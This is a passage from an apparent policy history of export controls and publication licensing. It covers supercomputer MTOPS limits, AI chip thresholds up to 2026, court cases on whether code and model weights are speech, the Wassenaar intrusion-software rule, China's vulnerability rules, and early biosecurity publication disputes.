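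The upper bound is the lowest speed needed for the important military uses that lie above the lower bound. To find it, Goodman and colleagues asked engineers to name the least powerful computer that could do their job, because engineers usually buy more power than a task needs. A large share of the roughly 600 research, design and testing applications in the analysis needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*).

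For 1995 the lower bound was about 4,200 MTOPS. The first important group of military uses above it, including some sonar and radar work, began at about 7,000. Any limit between the two could therefore be enforced and would protect those uses. The study's projections for the lower bound were 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. Once it reached 7,600, no enforceable limit could protect the uses that needed only 7,000. Officials could then raise the limit to protect the next group, which began at about 10,000 and included military weather forecasting and the simulation of nuclear explosions. Once no important use remained above the lower bound, no valid limit would exist.

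Both bounds involved considerable judgement. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that machines might become uncontrollable after one year instead of two, which would raise the lower bound. They also relied on American estimates of what each task required, although scientists with poor equipment may write more efficient programs. GAO was more critical, finding no empirical evidence for the claim that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable and noting that the study never estimated the cost of tracking them. The study's figure for how many units make a model hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand.

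GAO also objected that nobody had examined what countries such as China would do with faster computers. The study's sponsors had asked for that analysis, but its lead author said the government did not collect the necessary data. In June 1998 the Energy Department completed its own assessment, which concluded that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned test explosions. India and Pakistan had just tested nuclear weapons, and the data from those tests might let them make better use of machines rated between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS.

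Goodman and colleagues had written that nuclear weapons no longer justified the controls. Their view is compatible with the Energy Department's findings on India and Pakistan, because a dangerous use can need so little computing power that export limits cannot prevent it.

The government followed the study only in part when it set the limits. The 7,000 limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 matched the study's upper bound. The 2,000 limit for military buyers was less than half the lower bound, and officials could not explain to GAO how they chose it. By the study's reasoning, a Chinese weapons laboratory could get a machine twice that fast through a dealer. A low limit was still somewhat useful for flagging sales for closer review, a purpose Goodman and colleagues had suggested for limits near the lower bound.

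### Foreign availability

The Export Administration Act of 1979 contained an older test, called foreign availability, for identifying controls that no longer worked. An item met the test if controlled countries could get it without restriction from sources outside the United States, in large enough quantities and close enough in quality to the American product to make the control ineffective.

The 1995 figures show how this test could give a different answer from the lower bound. Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants a 4,000-MTOPS computer. The Galaxy-II, a Chinese machine that passed state testing in 1992, ran at 400 million floating-point operations a second, which is very roughly 400 MTOPS. India's Param 8600, also from 1992, reached about 1,500. Neither is comparable to what the laboratory wants, and Japan restricts its own exports, so the laboratory has no foreign source and the American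 control passes the legal test. But the lower bound also counts American machines that can no longer be controlled, and those run at 4,200 MTOPS. The laboratory can buy one second-hand, so an export limit of 2,000 or 3,000 MTOPS will not stop it.

In 1998, GAO and the Commerce Department disagreed over whether export limits on computers should depend on foreign availability. GAO found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated foreign sales, and that Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. It put the best confirmed Chinese machine at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000. It therefore concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. The Commerce Department called foreign availability an outdated Cold War concept because computers now moved so freely between markets. GAO replied that the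 department's annual report, published that March, had called setting limits above foreign availability the key to effective controls.

The Commerce Department had the better argument about buyers willing to use middlemen. GAO's test is more relevant to buyers who need the manufacturer to install and service a large system, because a second-hand dealer cannot provide that help.

Refusing a sale can also create foreign availability. Cray, the American supercomputer maker, applied in 1990 to sell a machine to India, and the deal collapsed in 1993 after a long licence review. By then India had built its own supercomputer, which it later marketed in competition with Cray. Johnston (1998) reports in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that business groups called the case a horror story. Supporters of strict controls answered that the delay had held back India's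 secret nuclear weapons work, and that India would not have needed to build a computer if it could have bought an equivalent elsewhere. They were probably right that no equivalent was available elsewhere in 1990, but the restrictions had also given India a reason to build one.

### How fast the limits rose

The table gives the speed above which an exporter needed an individual licence. The entries for 1991 and 1994 predate the tiers and give the general definition of a supercomputer.

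| Date | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 (announced) | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| October 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | No limit | 85,000 | 85,000 |
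| January 2002 (announced) | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The October 2000 figures come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which also ended the distinction between civilian and military buyers. In January 2001 the government merged Tier 2 into Tier 1. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that the 190,000 limit began on 5 March 2002, but a Federal Register notice that took effect that day still lists 85,000.

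Computers below a second, lower limit were free of nearly all these rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) set this limit at 2,000 MTOPS for every destination except embargoed countries and countries the United States accused of supporting terrorism. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002) raised the corresponding control level from 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS. A company could export computers between this level and the limits in the table without an individual licence if it met certain conditions.

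For civilian buyers in Tier 3, the limit rose 27-fold, from 7,000 in January 1996 to 190,000 in January 2002. It doubled every 15 months on average, compared with every 11 months for military buyers.

The rise was uneven. The civilian limit did not move for three and a half years, then went from 20,000 to 190,000 in less than two years, doubling about every seven months. Processors were not improving that fast, but officials had also changed their minds about how large a machine counted as an ordinary product. They stopped distinguishing between computers with four processors and those with eight in 2000, once parts for both were on sale everywhere. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the 190,000 limit matched a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

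### Objections to the increases

Supporters of strict controls opposed the increases from the start. When the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 to raise the limit from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS, Stephen Bryen, one of the best-known critics, called looser controls a "prescription for proliferation". He argued that the United States would repeat the mistakes that had helped Iraq arm, because no strong international system existed to review such sales. The limit rose only to 1,500 MTOPS. Johnston attributes the smaller increase to lobbying by the government's arms control agency, while McLoughlin and Fergusson say Japan had protested.

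In 1996 critics objected both to the higher limits and to letting exporters judge their own customers. Floyd Spence, who chaired the House committee on national security, complained that Congress had no chance to review the change. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had bought several American supercomputers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Silicon Graphics had sold them without a licence. The company said that Russian officials had described the work as environmental science, but the buyer stated on its own website that it designed nuclear explosives. Gary Milhollin, a campaigner against the spread of nuclear weapons, called the new arrangement a "dishonor system".

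The computers were rated at about 4,500 MTOPS, so their sale to a weapons laboratory was illegal under the 1996 limits. The case is therefore strong evidence against relying on the exporter to identify the buyer, but weak evidence against the higher limits. Congress changed this reliance on exporters in November 1997 by requiring companies to tell the Commerce Department about any planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country and giving officials ten days to object. Officials also had to visit the computers after delivery. Inspectors could confirm that a machine was where it should be, but could not easily tell what it was calculating. China did not agree to any visits until June 1998.

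A House committee led by Christopher Cox reported in May 1999 that Chinese buyers had got around the controls and were linking slower machines together to gain speed. The committee wanted a yearly assessment of the threat from computer exports to China. Two months later, the administration announced the next increase in the limits. The law now required the president to justify each increase to Congress in advance and describe the military uses it would make possible. GAO complained that the administration based its justifications on how widely available the computers were, without identifying the security interests the limits were meant to protect. GAO's *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) made a similar criticism of the increase to 190,000.

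This criticism was fair, since availability determines only the lower bound. A government that never estimates the upper bound cannot tell whether raising the limit gives up something important or whether its controls still protect anything. But a better threat assessment could not have made widely sold computers controllable again.

Industry argued that exports paid for the research that kept American companies ahead. By the mid-2000s, the controls had little effect on sales to China. In fiscal 2004, companies applied for licences to send China $35 million of computer equipment, technology and software, while American exports of computers and components to all countries came to $24 billion that year.

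### Clusters and the end of MTOPS

The limits applied to each computer separately, but a buyer could link several into a cluster, in which ordinary computers share a task over a network. The software for this was free to download by the mid-1990s. Ten machines rated at 1,900 MTOPS each would have needed no licence for Russia or China in 1996, even for a military buyer, and their combined theoretical speed was 19,000 MTOPS. GAO estimated that the computers at Chelyabinsk-70 would reach 9,000 MTOPS, and possibly 14,000, if the laboratory linked them.

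A cluster delivers more of that speed on some problems than on others. Computers analysing satellite images can each work on a separate batch and hardly need to communicate. In a weather forecast, conditions in each region affect the next, so the computers must constantly exchange results. The networks of the time were 10 to 100 times worse at this than the connections inside a supercomputer. Goodman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the military research and design programmes they examined could run on clusters of machines whose export could not be controlled. They decided against using clusters to set the lower bound because the remaining tasks still needed a single powerful computer.

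Networks soon improved, and three studies in 2000 and 2001 recommended abandoning MTOPS. In one of them, *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), GAO said the measure ignored how quickly a computer retrieved data from memory and how its parts were connected. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, thought no other measure would work either and wanted to end the controls. President Clinton had come to a similar view by January 2001, but the 1997 law required him to keep the controls. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

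In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser group of exporting countries that had replaced CoCom, adopted a new measure of computer performance proposed by the United States and Japan, called adjusted peak performance. It counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind of arithmetic that scientific simulations need. It multiplies the peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for other processors. The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of adjusted operations a second.

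The weights reflect how much of their peak speed the two types usually deliver on scientific problems. A vector supercomputer with a peak of one teraflop scores 0.9, while a machine with the same peak built from ordinary processors scores 0.3. The United States set the new limit at 0.75 in April 2006, so only the vector machine would exceed it.

The new formula was simpler to calculate for machines with many processors and better at identifying the computers most useful for weapons work. People could still build a cluster out of uncontrolled parts. By then the controls affected very little trade. In fiscal 2005 the Commerce Department approved 13 licences for computers, worth nearly $4.4 million in total.

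### From computers to AI chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department applied performance limits to the chips used to train and run AI models. Developers train large models on clusters of thousands of these chips, so a limit on single computers would have achieved little. The chips were easier to control than the workstations of the 1990s, since a handful of companies designed the best ones and factories in Taiwan made nearly all of them.

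Under the 2022 rule, a company needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it was handling. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the leading maker, sold a chip called the A100 that performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score was 312 × 16, or 4,992, and its links ran at 600 gigabytes a second, so it just met both conditions.

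Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing speed but slower links, at 400 gigabytes a second, and so needed no licence. It then made a Chinese version of its next chip, the H100, which scored nearly 16,000. This version, the H800, still had more than three times the performance named in the rule, but it needed no licence because its links were slower. Chinese developers lost some efficiency when they joined many chips together, but they kept nearly all the computing power.

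In October 2023 the department dropped the condition about links, so a chip needed a licence if its score, now called total processing performance, was at least 4,800. The department also added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92.

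Density matters because a company could otherwise divide a powerful chip into smaller ones and sell them together. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each piece would score 2,496, below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04, so it would still need a licence.

The rule also had an intermediate band. Exporters had to notify the government before sending China a data-centre chip with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of 2.9, so it fell just outside both parts of the band.

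The H20 was slow at the calculations used in training, but its memory was faster than the H100's. When a language model generates text, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast the text appears. The H20 was therefore good at running trained models. Like MTOPS, the 2023 measures did not include memory speed.

In April 2025 the department sent Nvidia an is-informed letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth, and Nvidia told investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August President Trump said Nvidia had agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue.

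In January 2025 the Biden administration also brought back country tiers, with a rule that sorted countries into three groups and capped the computing power that most of them could import. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its licensing policy for China, though exporters still needed a licence. Officials had generally refused applications for the more powerful chips. Under the new rule they would review applications case by case if the chip scored below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualified, with a score of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The exporter had to have the chips tested in the United States. For each product, the total computing power it sent to China could not exceed half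 of what it sold to American customers.

The test that Goodman and colleagues proposed in 1995 is harder to apply to these chips than to supercomputers. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, rates its Ascend 910C at about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 12,800. On speed alone, that puts the lower bound far above the 4,800 at which an American chip needs a licence. But training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, whereas a weapons designer in the 1990s needed only one fast computer. The export bureau's chief told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, so American limits could still restrict China's total computing power. The upper bound is uncertain too, because a developer limited to slower chips can still train a large model by paying for more chips and electricity.

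## Licensing the publication of software, 1991 to 2026

Export limits on computers and chips work only because somebody has to ship a physical object, but software can cross a border as text. In the 1990s, American programmers asked the courts whether the government could require a licence to publish software, citing the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

### PGP on disk and on paper

In 1991 the US Senate considered a crime bill with a nonbinding clause urging makers of communications systems to give the government a way to read encrypted messages. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, feared that a ban on strong encryption would follow. In June, before the clause failed, he released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that encrypts email with public-key cryptography. By 1995 PGP was using 128-bit keys, while companies could freely export only software limited to 40-bit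 keys.

Someone posted PGP to Usenet, a network of internet discussion groups, and it spread abroad. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of breaking the arms export rules. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a sworn statement for a later lawsuit, Zimmermann says customs officers detained him at an airport near Washington in November 1994 and questioned him without a lawyer, although he repeatedly asked for one.

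Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996 and would not say why, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). Zimmermann had always said that he did not put the program on the internet himself. In a mailing list post titled *Re*, McCullagh (1996) relayed a warning from the prosecutor, William Keane, who said, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export."

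While the investigation was still open, Zimmermann and MIT Press printed PGP's entire source code as a book. They chose a typeface that a scanner could read, so a buyer abroad could scan the pages and compile the text into working encryption software. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, reasoned that officials would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library.

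In January 1995 the press asked the State Department to confirm that the arms rules did not cover the book. The department did not reply. The press wrote again, gave the department ten days to answer, and published in March. Zimmermann heard informally that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA could not agree on what to say.

People used the loophole. In *The History of Code is Free Speech*, hoffmang9 recalls preparing a courier parcel of printed PGP code, which another activist sent. The shipping slip appeared on a Swedish website a few days later, and Commerce Department officials summoned one of those involved. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned and proofread thousands of printed pages to produce an international version of PGP.

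Philip Karn, an American engineer, had already tested whether export rules treated paper and disk differently. In 1994 he asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers, and the department said the book could be exported freely. He then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department said the disk needed a munitions licence.

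The arms rules exempted "technical data" in the public domain. Officials treated the printed code as exempt, but they classified the disk as a "defense article", like a cipher machine, and the exemption did not cover those. Anyone could turn the exempt item into the controlled one by scanning or typing out the code, so the distinction could not have delayed a foreign intelligence service for more than a few days. At most, it protected against people who would not go to that trouble, and the 40-bit limit also worked best against them.

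### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Karn sued to export his disk. In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case. The judge held that courts could not review the department's classification and that the rules were aimed at what the code did, not at any idea it expressed. Karn appealed, but the government then moved control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, and in January 1997 the appeals court sent the case back without deciding the speech question.

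Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, a cipher he had devised. It encrypts a message character by character, so two people can use it in a live conversation. He had the source code, instructions and a paper explaining the method. The State Department first told him that he needed a licence for all three. According to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, the department said in June 1995, after he had sued, that the code and instructions needed a licence but the paper did not.

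Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech. That December she found the State Department's licensing rules unconstitutional, and in August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department rules that had replaced them. *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that she found the new rules invalid as a prior restraint and ordered the department not to enforce them.

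In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, limited the ruling to encryption source code as used by cryptographers, who write it to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. A licensing official who can block the code can therefore block their scientific work. The majority expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version. The dissenting judge called encryption source code a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

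The government asked the court to rehear the case before a larger group of judges (Ogden, Mueller and colleagues, *Petition for Panel Hearing and Rehearing En Banc*). The court agreed on 30 September and withdrew the panel's opinion in an order signed by Hug (1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*).

The rehearing never took place. The encryption rules of January 2000 let people post publicly available source code online if they told the government where to find it, which gave Bernstein most of what he wanted. Accounts differ on how the case ended. Rozenshtein (2024) says in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the State Department settled. Krause (2026) writes in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, an appeals court's opinion on gun files, that the rehearing was withdrawn as moot, meaning there was nothing left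 to decide.

On either account, the Ninth Circuit's opinion does not bind any court, though judges may still borrow its reasoning, and many have. Hug's order did not withdraw Patel's three decisions, but a district judge's decision does not bind other judges, and the government has since rewritten the rules she struck down. Bernstein is therefore a weak authority for the slogan "code is speech", although people often cite it as the source.

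*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. He lost in the district court and appealed to the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states. In April, that court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. The court did not decide whether the export rules were lawful, and sent that question back to the district court with instructions to weigh the code's practical function.

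None of the three cases produced a Supreme Court ruling, mainly because the government changed its rules first. A judge in Fletcher's majority had suggested that the Supreme Court might review Bernstein's case, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*.

A year after Junger, the Second Circuit in New York considered a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), it accepted that both source code and object code can be speech when one programmer is communicating with another. It still upheld a ban on posting the program, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, which the court held was not speech. Under Corley, a programmer who proves that code is speech can still lose if the restriction serves an important purpose other than suppressing ideas and burdens no more speech than it needs to.

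### Files for printing guns

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. The State Department told the company to take them down while it decided whether they were subject to the arms export rules. People had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times.

Defense Distributed sued the State Department in 2015. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused by two votes to one to suspend the rules while the case went on. The majority thought the risk to national security outweighed the company's temporary loss, and did not decide whether the files were speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Certpool's copy of its docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*.

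In a settlement that became public in July 2018, the government then agreed to let the company publish and paid almost $40,000 towards its costs. A group of states sued at once, and on 31 July, the day before the company's planned launch, a federal judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement. The judge struck it down in November 2019 because officials had not followed the required procedures.

In January 2020 the government tried again with a formal rule that moved most civilian guns, and the technical information about them, from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, where published information is generally exempt. To meet the states' objection, the Commerce Department kept a licence requirement for posting files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. The Seattle judge blocked the transfer of the gun files too, but in April 2021 the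 Ninth Circuit lifted that order because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such changes.

The 2020 rule distinguishes exempt files from controlled ones by how much work the user still has to do, much as officials had distinguished Karn's book from his disk. A designer's model of a gun part usually has to go through a slicer, a program that turns the shape into instructions for a particular printer. Slicers are free and take minutes, so turning the exempt model into controlled instructions takes even less work than the equivalent step did for PGP.

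New Jersey went further in November 2018 by making it a crime to give anyone in the state, other than a licensed manufacturer, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or a part of one. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled against them unanimously.

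Krause, who wrote the opinion, rejected the argument that all code is speech. Purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use to express anything falls outside the First Amendment. To decide whether a file is protected, a judge must consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys. She also dismissed Junger's comparison with music, writing that playing a score is always expressive but a program can carry out a task without expressing anything.

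The company lost because it did not answer those questions in its complaint. It listed files "concerning" the Liberator without saying what was in them or which ones the law covered, and it had declined the district court's invitation to add details. The ruling therefore does not settle whether printable gun files are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even presents the ruling as improving technology companies' chances, since it confirmed that code can be protected.

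In August the company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue that the Third Circuit considered the code's function at the wrong stage. Under Junger, a court first accepts that code is speech, then considers what the code does when judging the government's reasons for restricting it. Under the Third Circuit's test, a publisher must prove that the code is expressive before the government has to justify the restriction. They add that the files do nothing by themselves, since someone must still supply a printer, materials, other software and judgement.

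New Jersey waived its right to reply, but the justices asked for a response, and the state filed one on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). At the start of December, the justices had not decided whether to take the case. If they take it, they still might not rule on code, because the petition also asks them to settle a dispute between Texas and New Jersey courts over where the case belongs.

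### Are model weights speech?

Most of the arguments about AI model weights, which developers can post online as easily as Bernstein could have posted Snuffle, now come from the same cases. No appeal court has ruled on weights, and the four appeal opinions on code would give judges different starting points.

| Court | When is code speech? | What about code that only machines normally read? |
|---|---|---|
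| Ninth Circuit, 1999 (withdrawn) | When cryptographers use source code to express ideas | No opinion |
| Sixth Circuit, 2000 | Source code always is | Not decided |
| Second Circuit, 2001 | When a programmer communicates with another programmer | Can be speech |
| Third Circuit, 2026 | When the facts show an expressive use | Depends on the facts |

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues against First Amendment protection for model weights. People write source code partly for other people to read, he says, but weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot interpret by looking at them. Their main use is to tell a computer how to run the model. The possibility of learning from weights isn't enough to protect them, because people can learn from anything. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor: the best way to explain a new padlock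 may be to hand one over, but that does not make the padlock speech. Mark and Scher similarly conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

A group of digital-rights organisations and academics led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla told the Commerce Department in 2024 that export controls on publishing model weights could hinder scientific dialogue and might violate the First Amendment. In 2026 EFF, which had represented Bernstein, criticised the government's order on two Anthropic models and argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did. Part of its argument is that users need good software to express themselves.

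Rozenshtein accepts some of this. A government could not ban a video game on the grounds that people can't read its object code, because players have a right to the game. Limits on weights might likewise infringe the rights of people who can't use a model without them. He thinks few people are in that position, since most use models through a company's servers. He also accepts that someone might release weights as a protest, though the government could still win such a case.

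His claim that weights aren't a means of communication is strongest for someone who downloads a model to run a chatbot, and weaker for researchers who exchange weights to study how models work. These researchers need computers to analyse the weights, but so do biologists who exchange genome sequences. Under the Third Circuit's test, the same file could be speech when sent to a researcher but not when sent to someone who wants to run a chatbot, and a developer who posts weights on a public website sends them to both.

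A licence requirement for publication is a prior restraint, and courts generally require such schemes to set a short deadline for the official's decision, provide prompt review by a judge and clearly limit the official's discretion. The Ninth Circuit panel faulted the encryption rules for lacking these safeguards. Mark and Scher think that a licensing scheme for AI models could satisfy the courts if it included them, even if the courts held that weights are speech.

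### The control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the exporting countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted a software control in response to European companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. Unlike the encryption rules, which specified the key lengths that programmers could safely export, this control had no numerical threshold.

The control defines "intrusion software" as software that evades a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and that also either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate such software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because the owner of an infected laptop would then have needed a licence to take it abroad.

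This definition describes a function and contains no capability threshold. It covers both a police spyware system that can watch thousands of phones and a test program that opens the calculator on one laptop to prove that a flaw is real. Defensive researchers routinely write such tests because manufacturers often want proof before they fix anything.

In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed applying the control in the United States. Companies would have needed a licence to export to any country except Canada, and officials would generally have refused applications for tools that used flaws unknown to the manufacturer.

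Suppose an engineer in California had discovered how a malicious web page could take over a browser made in Germany. Under the proposal, she could have told the German company that the flaw existed. But she would have needed a licence to explain how to get past the browser's defences, because that would have meant exporting technology for developing intrusion software. She could have posted the same explanation on a public website without a licence, because the export rules exempt published information, even though criminals could have read it there before the company had a fix. The proposal thus made it harder to report the details responsibly to the company than to publish them recklessly. If she had worked with a foreign colleague in the same office, the deemed export rule would have applied to their conversations as well.

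Google told the department it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Makers of commercial penetration-testing tools, which companies use to find weaknesses by attacking their own networks, objected that the rule covered their products directly. HP withdrew that year from sponsoring a contest in Tokyo because it was unsure how the Wassenaar rules applied. Researchers at the contest won prizes for finding flaws, which HP then reported to manufacturers. The department received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical, and shelved the proposal.

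American officials went back to the other members, and in December 2017 the group agreed on exemptions. The technology control no longer applies to people who share information to get a vulnerability fixed or to respond to a cyberattack. The members also exempted software that only installs authorised updates, and narrowed the range of tools covered from those that "operate" intrusion software to those that command and control it.

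The Commerce Department issued its own rule in October 2021, effective the following March. The rule added a licence exception that covers most cybersecurity exports, depending largely on the buyer. Exporters generally need a licence to sell the controlled tools to government users in countries that raise security concerns, and to many private users in places such as China and Russia. They also need one if they know, or have reason to know, that the buyer will use the tool on somebody's system without permission.

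Evans (2019), in *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, found that Wassenaar took at least a year to change its control lists and that the United States then took 8.5 months on average to adopt the changes. The United States took nearly eight years to adopt the intrusion-software control. Evans, who studies security controls on research, expected early definitions of a new technology to describe it instead of setting a numerical limit, and recommended giving those definitions expiry dates.

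The control has had some effect in Europe, where governments adopted it sooner. In 2016 Italy revoked the broad export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company whose leaked emails had revealed sales to Sudan and Ethiopia. The company then had to apply for individual licences to sell outside the European Union. But it had been able to export under a licence after the control came into force, which suggests that officials' willingness to refuse licences mattered more than the definition.

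### China's rules on vulnerabilities

China, by contrast, has since 1 September 2021 required companies that make software or network equipment to report any vulnerability in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Two days is rarely long enough to write and test a fix, so the ministry often learns about a flaw while it is still open to attack.

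The rules set no reporting deadline for independent researchers, but they limit what researchers can publish:

- They may not publish a vulnerability before the manufacturer has a fix, unless they first assess the need with the manufacturer and report to the authorities.
- When they publish, they must release the fix or other protective measures at the same time.
- They may not publish tools made specifically to exploit a vulnerability.
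- They may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's manufacturer.

Some of these limits resemble ordinary practice, since most researchers give a manufacturer time to fix a flaw before they publish it. The American exemptions of 2017 let researchers share details across borders with anyone who helps to fix the flaw. The Chinese rules prohibit most of that sharing and give the state early access to the details.

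The ministry soon showed that it expected more than the text required. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging program used on servers around the world, and reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains the program. The ministry learned of it about two weeks later, from someone else. It suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, although the company had not made the program and had followed normal practice in reporting the flaw.

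Microsoft reported in November 2022 that hackers linked to the Chinese state were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and judged that the reporting rules had probably contributed. The timing is consistent with that judgment, but Microsoft could not trace particular attacks to particular reports, and these groups had been getting better at finding flaws before the rules began. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso provided part of the missing evidence in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American research institute. They found that the industry ministry shares the reports it collects with other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

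## Research on dangerous pathogens, 2001 to 2026

A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks of hearing about it. Vaccines take much longer to develop, so a paper on how a disease could become more dangerous may remain useful to an attacker for years.

Since the anthrax letters of 2001, American law has required laboratories to register before they can hold any biological agent on a federal list. No similar law covers unclassified knowledge about those agents, and NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on fundamental research, discourages officials from restricting results without classifying them. The government has therefore relied mostly on advice to journals and conditions on grants.

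### The mousepox and 1918 influenza papers

In early 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and other Australian scientists reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed normally resistant mice, including some that had been vaccinated. They had altered the virus to try to make pest mice infertile. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and readers worried that somebody could alter smallpox in the same way.

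In 2003 a group of journal editors agreed that they would sometimes change or reject a paper because its possible harm outweighed its benefits. The US government then created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could review research but could not stop anyone from publishing it.

The board reviewed its first major case in 2005, when government scientists and their colleagues reconstructed the influenza virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. The board voted unanimously that their paper should be published. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote afterwards that he would have published it even if the board had objected, unless the government had classified it.

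### The H5N1 dispute

By 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely spread between people. That September, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

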